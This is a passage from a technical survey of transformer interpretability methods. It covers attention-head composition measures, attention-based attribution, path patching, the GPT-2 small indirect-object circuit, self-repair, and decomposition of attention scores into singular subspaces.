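In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the three separate scores. For the simple account, $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90 \approx 0.36$. Moderate errors in the queries, keys and values therefore compound into a poor explanation overall. The model does use induction through a previous-token head, but the single term $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A_{prev} \otimes W$ describes only part of how these heads choose a position. The scores would also be lower if the test included all tokens.

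### Why composition scores can mislead

In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues found that heads known to interact didn't reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. The singular value decomposition shows one reason. Let $\sigma_b$ and $u_b$ be the singular values and write directions of the earlier head's $N$, and let $\sigma'_a$ and $v'_a$ be the singular values and read directions of $M$. Then

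$$C(M,N)^2 = \frac{\sum_a \sum_b (\sigma'_a)^2\, \sigma_b^2\, (v_a'^{\,T} u_b)^2}{\sum_a (\sigma'_a)^2 \; \sum_b \sigma_b^2} .$$

The score weights the overlap of two directions by the squares of both their singular values. Suppose each matrix has singular values 3 and 1, and the two heads share exactly one direction. The score is 0.9 if that direction is the strongest in both matrices and 0.1 if it is the weakest in both. A narrow channel that carries important information can therefore have little effect on the score because larger directions outweigh it.

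The weights also depend on matrices that are largely irrelevant to the connection. For Q-composition, we want to know whether $h_2$'s queries read what $h_1$ writes, but the singular values of $W_{QK}$ also depend on the keys. The Frobenius norm also gives the average effect on inputs that vary equally in all directions, while real residual stream vectors vary much more in some directions.

Merullo and colleagues obtained clearer results by splitting the earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 singular pieces and scoring each separately. One piece of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces on composition with mover head 9.9. Removing the highest-scoring piece from a single inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%, though removing it from head 7.3 alone had little effect. The method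 worked for their examples of Q- and V-composition but not for K-composition.

#### Comparing subspaces with the projection kernel

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira take a different approach in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They ignore singular values and compare the whole subspace that one head writes to with the subspace that another head's queries, keys or values read from. To do this, one finds the closest pair of unit vectors, one from each subspace, then the closest pair perpendicular to these, and so on. If the angles between the pairs are $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{d_{head}}$, the projection kernel is

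$$PK = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{head}} \cos^2 \theta_k = \|U^T U'\|_F^2 ,$$

where the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. If two subspaces have five dimensions in common and are otherwise perpendicular, PK is 5. It doesn't change under the equivalent rewritings of a head's weights, because these preserve the subspaces.

For random subspaces, the average is $d_{head}^2/d_{model}$. In GPT-2 small, this is $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1, so even a modest excess stands out.

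In a two-layer attention-only model, the K-composition values of PK were high only between the best induction head and each of two previous-token heads. The composition score was high for just one of these pairs and noisier elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, the two measures agreed well across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, which matter most when searching for circuits, the correlations were only −0.25 for Q, −0.11 for K and 0.19 for V.

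Yamagiwa and colleagues then tested how well each measure ranked pairs containing heads with known roles, mainly from the circuit for the John and Mary sentences. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| Measure | Q | K | V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
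| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |

Linear CKA is a standard similarity measure, included for comparison. Since 36 of the 144 heads had known roles, a random ranking would score roughly 0.25, which is close to the composition score's average. PK also had the best average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, though it was worse than linear CKA for V in GPT-2 small.

PK also pointed to head 4.7 in GPT-2 small as a hub, with strong links from many earlier heads and to many later ones. In this head, each token attends mainly to itself. The head may relay information between layers, but the residual stream already does this, so the head's purpose remains unclear.

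Because PK ignores singular values, it gives a direction that a head barely uses as much weight as the head's strongest one. It also misses some known connections, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of inhibition heads. A head outside the known classes counts as an error in these tests, even if it composes with other heads on a different task.

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) measure interaction on actual texts instead. For a later attention head, they compute the standard deviation of one component's contributions to the head's attention scores across all key positions. A component that adds the same amount to every score gets zero, which is appropriate because this doesn't change the softmax output. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, this measure and a similar one for MLPs predicted how much removing a component's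 communication would harm the model's predictions, with rank correlations within layers between 0.72 and 0.96. Unlike PK, this method needs texts, so it can miss connections that the model doesn't use on the chosen texts.

### Where the expansion breaks down

An attention-only model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer has $(1+H)^L$ paths from input to output, because at each layer a path can go through any head or skip the layer. Two layers of 12 heads give 169 paths, while 12 such layers give about 23 trillion. An attention score in the twelfth layer expands into $13^{22}$ terms, because it is computed from two vectors that are each a sum over $13^{11}$ paths. Researchers can stop the expansion early and write the residual stream as a sum of component outputs. This sum is short and exact, but the origin of each output still needs explaining.

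MLP layers are a more basic obstacle. An MLP first computes a linear combination of the residual stream for each neuron, called its pre-activation, and then applies a nonlinear function. In the first block of a model, the pre-activations at position $i$ have an expansion just like that of the logits:

$$a_i = W_I W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_I W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j ,$$

where $W_I$ contains the neurons' input weights. We can therefore see how much each token excites a neuron directly or through a head. After the last MLP, the effect of each neuron on the logits is linear again. But the nonlinear function between these steps prevents us from multiplying out a path. If two heads contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron that sets negative values to zero, the neuron outputs 1. Treating the heads separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

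MLPs contain about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and many heads depend on their outputs. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected attention-only analysis to explain less than the remaining third. Large models still contain circuits made mainly of attention heads, including induction heads that use K-composition with previous-token heads. A later section covers feature-based accounts of induction.

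Chen and colleagues extend paths through MLPs by freezing neuron activations as well as attention patterns. A head with a frozen pattern is still a linear function of its values, but an MLP with frozen activations writes a constant vector regardless of its input. The method therefore divides each neuron's credit among earlier components in proportion to their contributions to its pre-activation. In the example above, the heads would receive 300% and −200% of the credit. These shares can become very large when contributions nearly cancel, so the method sets a minimum size for the denominator.

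They also divide a head's credit equally between its queries, keys and values, which is another convention. Even so, the method recovered the known connections in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts. Among upstream attention heads outside the first layer, inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 as inputs to the mover heads' queries and appeared in every case. As inputs to the same heads' keys, they had a median rank of 10 and appeared in 48% of cases. Previous-token heads appeared among the inputs to the induction heads' keys in 98% of cases.

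A component can receive high credit without being necessary. First-layer components received high credit even on control prompts without the task. Most components from the known circuit appeared much less often on these controls, so comparing task prompts with controls helps identify the components that matter for the task.

Normalisation makes paths through different layers hard to compare. A path through a single second-layer head is multiplied by a factor $1/\sigma$ in that layer and another before the unembedding, while a path through a virtual head is also multiplied by one in the first layer. Removing a head also changes the factors in later layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* studies how models partly compensate for a removed head, and attributes possibly 30% of this compensation in direct effects to changes in the normalisation factor alone. The loss after an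 ablation can therefore understate how much the removed path contributed, even if no other component compensates for it.

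## Tracing information between positions

Composition scores describe which heads can pass information to each other. To find out which earlier tokens and heads influenced a particular prediction, researchers have to trace the information through a run of the model on that text. The simplest methods use only attention weights. More complete ones also account for what the heads move, how layers combine, and what happens when a component changes.

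### Attention weights as explanations

Attention patterns take no extra work to obtain and are easy to draw as heatmaps over a text. Many researchers read these heatmaps as explanations, assuming that the words with the most attention were responsible for the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption, mostly on recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different attention weights should lead to a different prediction.

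Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could often give nearly the same prediction. On film reviews, the ranking of words by attention had an average Kendall correlation of 0.37 with their ranking by gradients, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. In a task of telling posts about hockey from posts about baseball, both correlations were below 0.15. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01, and often found them. In one negative review, attention could move from "waste" to "was" with essentially the same result.

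The correlations were much higher, about 0.65 on the film reviews, in models that processed each word separately before averaging. This suggests that they were lower in recurrent networks because the vector at "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so attention to that position isn't attention to that word alone. A transformer's vectors also contain information from other positions after the first layer.

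Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search adjusted the weights directly, separately for each text, and left out the part of the model that computes them. The search therefore didn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. To find out, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original's predictions while attending differently. Such models did exist, although their weights were less extreme than those from the search. To compare the weights, they used them as fixed guides for a simple network that sees each word in isolation. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect:

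| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights are useful to a network that did not produce them, so they capture something about which words matter. In three of the four tasks, the alternative weights work much worse. But a model can reach the same predictions with different weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter advise against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction, though it may still provide a plausible one.

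*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for measuring how much each input word mattered with methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, does not expect the dispute to end soon. Circuit analysis needs only the narrower claim that an attention pattern shows where a head reads, but that we need other evidence to know what information the head moves and whether the model uses it.

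### Different weights with the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found a related problem in transformers that follows from the dimensions alone. A head's output at query position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$. If we add a number $\delta_j$ to each weight, the output stays the same and the weights still sum to one whenever

$$\sum_j \delta_j\, W_{OV}\, x_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0 .$$

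If a query position's attention weights change but their total and the head's output do not, the changes must sum to zero, and so must the vectors $W_{OV} x_j$ multiplied by those changes. These vectors span at most $d_{head}$ dimensions, so the conditions amount to at most $d_{head} + 1$ independent equations. With more keys than that, the equations have nonzero solutions. Softmax makes every weight positive, so adding a small enough multiple of a solution keeps them all positive. For a 64-dimensional head, any query position with more than 65 keys therefore has infinitely many sets of weights that give the same output.

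Different attention weights can give the same output. If a head of dimension 1 attends to three keys with values 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7. These sum to less than one, and in other cases some are negative. The third key has the largest effective attention, although the head attended most to the second. Effective attention therefore depends on the values as well as the attention weights.

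In BERT, effective attention diverged from the raw attention weights as texts grew longer than 64 tokens. The raw weights had a peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which disappeared in effective attention because it had no effect on the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

The proof doesn't show that the model could have produced the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, which counts only weights that the head could obtain from its own queries and keys. And if we want to know why a head attended where it did, we have to explain the actual weights, even if other weights would have had the same effect.

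### Weighting by the values

The head's output is a sum of the vectors $A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$, so we can measure each key position's contribution by the length of its vector, $A_{ij}\,\|W_{OV} x_j\|$. In the three-token example, the head at the second position of a b c gives a and b weights of 0.5 each. The value of b is zero, so their contributions are 0.5 and 0.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, applied this measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separator tokens that received more attention tended to have shorter transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the view that heads attend to separators when they have no information to move. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them short vectors, since a word's frequency was closely related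 to the length of its vector but hardly to its attention weight.

Value weighting needs only one run of the model and gives one number for each pair of positions in a head. But it measures only the lengths of vectors, not their directions. Two long vectors can cancel when the head adds them, and a long vector may point in a direction that no later layer uses. The measure also covers only one layer at a time, so a large contribution from position $j$ may consist of information that earlier heads moved there from other positions.

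### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in 2020 to trace attention back to the input tokens. It averages the patterns of all heads in a layer, mixes the average equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the results for all layers:

$$\hat{A}^{\ell} = \tfrac12\, \mathrm{Id} + \tfrac{1}{2H} \sum_h A^{\ell,h} , \qquad R = \hat{A}^{L} \cdots \hat{A}^{2} \hat{A}^{1} .$$

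Row $i$ of $R$ is a distribution over the input tokens. Suppose a model has two layers with one head each. The first head attends to the preceding position, and the second attends from position 3 to position 2 and otherwise to its own position. Then

$$\hat{A}^{2}\hat{A}^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} .$$

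The third position receives a weight of 0.25 from the first token through the virtual head $A^2A^1$, although neither head attends from position 3 to position 1.

Rollout keeps the attention patterns of the path expansion but discards the OV matrices. If the second head can't read anything the first one writes, $W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1 = 0$ and nothing from the first token reaches the third position through the two heads, but rollout still gives 0.25. Rollout also ignores MLPs, and resting positions distort it badly. In a causal model, the first position attends only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. If heads give the first token half their attention on average, rollout assigns it at least $1 - 0.75^{12} \approx 97\%$ of the weight after 12 layers, even if that token's value vectors are close to zero.

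Information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, avoid some of this by using the vectors themselves. The method starts from the prediction and passes credit backward through the residual stream, measuring sizes by sums of absolute values. One run gives a score for every token and component. Chen and colleagues point out that the scores have no sign, so they don't distinguish a head that lowers the logit of the right answer from one that raises it. They also note that the method follows only the values, so it gives no credit to a head whose output affects only where a later head attends.

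### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution restores the sign by measuring how much each component contributes to a chosen logit. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs $c$, and researchers usually look at the difference between the logits of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $b$. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the corresponding rows of $W_U$, written as columns, then apart from a constant

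$$\text{logit}_a - \text{logit}_b = \sum_c d^{\,T} c , \qquad d = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, P\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,(w_a - w_b) ,$$

where $P$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ belong to the final normalisation step. Each term is one component's signed contribution. For a single token, Chen and colleagues replace $w_b$ with the average of all the unembedding vectors, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

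The terms add up exactly, but they depend on the recorded $\sigma$, which would change if we removed a component. The method also doesn't measure indirect effects. A previous-token head may score near zero even though an induction head would fail without it. To find such heads, we have to intervene on the model and observe the effects.

### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, developed path patching to measure how one head affects another part of the model without going through other heads. It requires two versions of a text. In their case, the original was a sentence such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", and the replacement had the same structure but three unrelated names. To test the path from a head $h$ to a receiver, such as the queries of a later head or the final residual stream, they proceeded as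 follows:

1. Run the model on both texts and save all activations.
2. Run it on the original again. Give $h$ its output from the replacement text and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Let the MLPs recompute, and save what the receiver would now get.
3. Run it on the original once more, changing only the receiver's input to the saved one. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual.

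The change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" measures how important this path is. Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 excludes routes from $h$ to the receiver through a third head, but routes through MLPs still count as direct.

Path patching captures effects on values and also on queries and keys, which the earlier methods in this section miss. However, it needs a separate experiment for every path. The result also depends on the replacement text, because the test detects only information that differs between the original and replacement texts. Path patching shows that a path matters, but further tests are needed to establish what information the path carries.

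### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. They counted each of these cases as a success, even if another word had a higher logit than both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% on the same task, so the success rate probably depends on the prompts and the scoring.

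They started at the logits and worked backward, looking each time for the heads that affected those they had already found. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads:

| Role | Heads | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after first "John" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | word after first "John" |
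| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

The mover heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.

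The mover heads attend to "Mary" because of the inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from the inhibition heads to the mover heads' queries, more of the attention went to the first "John". The inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two, they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the names, the positions or both had changed. The table gives the resulting logit differences:

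| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" instead of "John" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The position and name signals both affect the logit difference, but position has the larger effect. The logit difference is approximately $2.31p + 0.99n$, where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $n$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or swapped name. Adding text before the sentence made no difference, so the position signal is probably relative, something like "the name this many tokens back".

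The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal through the inhibition heads' values. Patching their outputs to change the position signal lowered the logit difference almost as much as patching the inhibition heads themselves. Patching them to change only the repeated name had less than 8% of that effect. Induction heads normally promote the token they attend to, but here their output serves as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out from the weights how the heads encode this pointer, and they left the role of the MLPs largely unexplained. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the task impossible.

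### Self-repair

To check that they had found all the mover heads, Wang and colleagues removed the three they knew. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, the backup movers in the table, had started to perform the same function and the negative mover heads had become less negative. Before the removal, only four of the eight backup heads resembled mover heads. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one copied mainly the first "John", and one tracked the subject of the clause.

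Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes removal a poor measure of a head's importance. If a head contributes 2 to a logit difference and later components raise their own contributions by 1.8 when it is removed, the total falls by only 0.2, a tenth of the head's normal contribution. Path patching to the final residual stream avoids most of this problem because it holds the other heads fixed. Patching paths to earlier receivers doesn't avoid it in the same way, because later heads recompute in step 3.

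Kamath and colleagues suspect the same effect in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop it from copying a name, they had to alter the keys of roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they also froze the attention patterns of all other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. This suggests that some heads begin to attend to the name only when others stop.

The cause is unclear. Wang and colleagues suggest dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so favours robustness, but they did not test this. As described earlier, changes in the normalisation factor may explain part of the effect without any head taking over another's function.

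### How complete is the circuit?

Because of the backup heads, a circuit can perform well and still leave out much of what the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore used three tests. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the whole model, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference of the circuit when every other head's output is fixed at its average over sentences with three unrelated names.

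The first test is faithfulness, which requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. $F(C)$ was 87% of $F(M)$, which was 3.56. But a circuit with about half as many heads, and no backup or negative movers, did about as well, so a circuit can pass this test with parts missing.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after both lose the same heads. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

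$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. If a model had two identical circuits for a task and we had found only one, that circuit would be faithful. Removing it from both sides would reveal the problem, because the model would still work. The 26-head circuit passed when $K$ was random or consisted of all heads with one role, while the smaller circuit failed. When Wang and colleagues searched for the worst $K$, however, the difference reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The sets responsible mixed heads from several roles and had no obvious interpretation.

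The last test, minimality, requires every head to matter in some situation. All 26 did, though some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value.

If the model finds the right name by detecting the repeated one, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time. Repeating "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. An initial look at GPT-2 medium again found only a few heads with large direct effects, but not all of them attended to the two names. Later sections describe how other researchers traced signals in the GPT-2 small circuit through singular vectors and features.

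### Attribution graphs

The nodes of the indirect-object circuit are whole heads, so the circuit doesn't show what information passes between them. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs to trace this information at the level of features. The method replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP's output using a few active features at a time. Each active feature is a node, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes to another. The method freezes the attention patterns so that these contributions are additive.

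Kamath and colleagues describe a case that an attribution graph only partly explains. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the name's position in the text to the "Sally" logit. This edge indicates that the model copied the name, but the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than any other word.

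The formula for an edge shows why. Suppose a feature with direction $v_s$ and strength $a_s$ is active at key position $j$, and a later node at query position $i$ reads along direction $u$. Ignoring normalisation, the edge through a single head is

$$a_s\, A_{ij}\; u^T W_{OV}\, v_s .$$

The graph treats $A_{ij}$ as a recorded number, so it has no edges for whatever made that number large, such as the word "Aunt" before "Sally", which acts through the queries and keys. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the answer "B" came from the letter B in the question, but not how the model chose B over A and C. To explain what the graph leaves out, Kamath and colleagues split attention scores into pairs of features (QK attribution), as a later section describes. They first had to find out which heads carried an edge.

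### Head loadings

A head loading is the part of an edge that a particular head carries. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so the source feature adds $a_s v_s$ to the vector at position $j$. Head $h$ multiplies this by its OV matrix and its attention weight, and writes $A^h_{ij}\, a_s W_{OV}^h v_s$ at position $i$. The target feature's part of the vector there is $a_t v_t$. The head loading is the dot product of the two:

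$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^T\, W_{OV}^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ij} .$$

If the strengths are 2 and 3, the bracket is 0.5 and the attention weight is 0.8, the loading is 2.4. A second head with the same strengths and bracket but an attention weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.3, so the first head accounts for most of the connection. Summing over all heads gives the part of the edge that goes through attention. The rest goes through the MLP or stays in the residual stream. Since feature directions usually overlap, a head's output can contribute to several target features at once.

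This formula only works if the two features are one layer apart. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of paths between them grows exponentially with the distance, as in the path expansion. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by checkpointing, which means rewriting the residual stream as features at every layer. Each edge then spans a single layer and has one loading per head, and longer paths become chains of edges with a named feature at every step.

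One alternative is to apply sparse autoencoders to the output of each attention layer, and another is to replace attention layers with a kind of transcoder. In both cases, errors built up across layers until they dominated the graph. Checkpointing the residual stream has a different drawback, because without transcoders the steps through MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the text being analysed.

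Head loadings can reveal a difference that is not visible in the features. When Haiku has to say whether a banana is yellow or red, similar features at "banana" feed into a feature for plausible properties in one case and a feature for discordant statements in the other. The source features don't clearly explain the different outcomes, but different heads carry the edges in each case.

### Attention and MLPs as lookups

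The method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* also follows information through queries, keys and values, but it doesn't need trained features or interventions. As explained earlier, Chen and colleagues divide the credit for a prediction among earlier components, step by step, until it reaches the input tokens. They can use the same procedure for attention and MLPs because both write a weighted sum of the form

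$$\sum_n \varphi(S)_n\, U_n .$$

In an attention head, $n$ runs over the key positions, $S$ contains the attention scores, $\varphi$ is softmax, and $U_n = W_{OV} x_n$. In an MLP, $n$ runs over the neurons, $S$ contains their pre-activations, $\varphi$ is the activation function, and $U_n$ is the fixed vector that neuron $n$ writes. If a component has credit $I$ for pushing in direction $d$, each entry receives

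$$I_n = I\; \frac{\varphi(S)_n\; d^{\,T} U_n}{\sum_m \varphi(S)_m\; d^{\,T} U_m} .$$

The method then divides $I_n$ among earlier components according to how much each contributed to $S_n$. For attention, the full version also traces credit through the queries and values.

When all three were included, the right name received the most credit of any token in 97% of 100 sentences like the one about John and Mary, compared with 21% when credit went through the keys alone. A method that only detects copying could also pass this test, so Chen and colleagues asked which tokens supported the wrong answer, "John". The first "John" received 22% of the positive credit and the second only 7%, about as much as an unrelated name in the same place. This fits the circuit, in which the second "John" triggers the inhibition. The first "John" also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models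 they tested, which ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The order of these credits is more meaningful than their sizes, which depend on the minimum that the method sets for its denominators. In a test on ten sentences, the correct name's average share of credit rose from 22% to 42% as the minimum increased, and with no minimum the ranking broke down. Chen and colleagues also chose their preferred settings partly by how well they worked on this task, so the agreement with the known circuit in GPT-2 small is not a fully independent check of the method.

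The method and path patching give different results for one connection in GPT-2 small. The method ranks duplicate-token heads as the top attention-head input to the induction heads' queries, and finds this connection in every case. Wang and colleagues tested the same queries by path patching and found no significant effect from any head. Both results could be correct, because a duplicate-token head may supply much of an induction head's score on the original sentence even if replacing its output barely changes the final answer.

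## Splitting attention scores into subspaces

In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, the inhibition heads change where the mover heads attend. An inhibition head can write in 64 dimensions and a mover head's queries read from 64, but the information that matters may occupy only a few of these. Several methods look for those few dimensions by splitting the attention score, without training a dictionary of features.

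### A score as a sum of 64 products

As shown earlier, the singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ splits a score into one product for each singular piece:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{head}} \sigma_k\,(u_k^T x_i)(v_k^T x_j) .$$

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that when a head in GPT-2 small attends strongly to one token, a few of the 64 terms usually account for almost all of the score.

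A rule separates these terms from the rest by treating the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise. Suppose a score of 13 is the sum of 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The four smallest terms add up to −1, so the rule treats them as noise and keeps 9 and 5.

On 256 sentences like the one about John and Mary, the rule typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. Inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly used about six pieces. Previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, which makes sense for a head that has to check whether two tokens are identical. The rule also kept few terms on 256 unrelated texts.

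The small numbers of pieces kept are weaker evidence than they seem, because the rule cancels positive terms against negative ones. If 64 numbers drawn at random from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 add up to 8, which is not unusual, the rule keeps only about four of them. Stronger evidence is that a head uses the same pieces in different sentences, and an entirely different set when it isn't attending strongly to any token.

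### From a term back to its source

The vector $x_i$ is a sum of the outputs $o_i^c$ of earlier components, so each term splits further:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sum_c \sigma_k\,(u_k^T o_i^c)(v_k^T x_j) .$$

This is exact with a frozen normalisation scale. If the component is an attention head $h$, its part along $u_k$ comes from the positions it attended to:

$$u_k^T o_i^h = \sum_m A_{im}^h\; u_k^T W_{OV}^h\, x_m .$$

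The row vector $u_k^T W_{OV}^h$ describes a channel between the two heads. It contains the single direction that $h$ must read at position $m$ to affect piece $k$ of the later head's score. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues looked for such channels mostly in the weights and picked one or two pieces by hand. Franco and Crovella let the text determine which pieces matter, and trace them as follows:

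1. Choose a head that puts more than half its attention on one key position, other than the first position in the text.
2. Split the score and keep the set $\mathcal{S}$ of pieces that the rule selects.
3. For every earlier head, compute $\sum_{k \in \mathcal{S}} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\, u_k^T o_i^h$ at the query position and $\sum_{k \in \mathcal{S}} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\, v_k^T o_j^h$ at the key position, with signs chosen so that positive values raise the score.
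4. Keep the smallest set of heads whose contributions reach 70% of the total.
5. Repeat from each of these heads that itself attends mostly to one token.

The sums in step 3 only estimate shares of the score because they leave out how far the vector at the other position extends along its own direction.

Franco and Crovella asked which heads contributed to the queries of mover heads 9.9 and 10.0. When they used all 64 pieces, many heads scored highly and the known connections didn't stand out. When they used only a few selected pieces, inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both mover heads. Merullo and colleagues had found the channel from 8.6 to 9.9 using a different method.

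The full trace started from the three mover heads. Its most frequent connections involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads it could have reached in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Those 16 include the three starting heads, so the overlap slightly overstates the agreement. The trace also included heads that the original circuit lacks, such as head 2.8, which attends to the verb "gave" and feeds both the previous-token head 4.11 and the inhibition head 8.6.

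To test the connections, Franco and Crovella removed an earlier head's output from the selected subspace, or added it a second time. Removal lowered the model's preference for the correct name in almost all the cases they tested, and doubling raised it. The changes were so small that the residual stream vectors before and after a change at the receiving head generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999. However, removing some signals at the input of mover head 9.6 improved the model's answers even though it reduced the head's attention scores.

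The method traces only attention heads, so it leaves out what the MLPs contributed. It also follows only positive terms, although Franco and Crovella saw large negative terms that help determine when a head does not attend.

### Singular directions and features

The decomposition does not guarantee that a singular direction corresponds to a variable the model uses. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) notes that several studies had assumed this correspondence without a sound justification. One argument for it is that training might produce it. Among all matrices of fixed norm, the one that gives the highest score from $x$ to $y$ is a multiple of $x y^T$, so a head that has to attend from $x$ to $y$ might develop a singular piece with exactly these directions.

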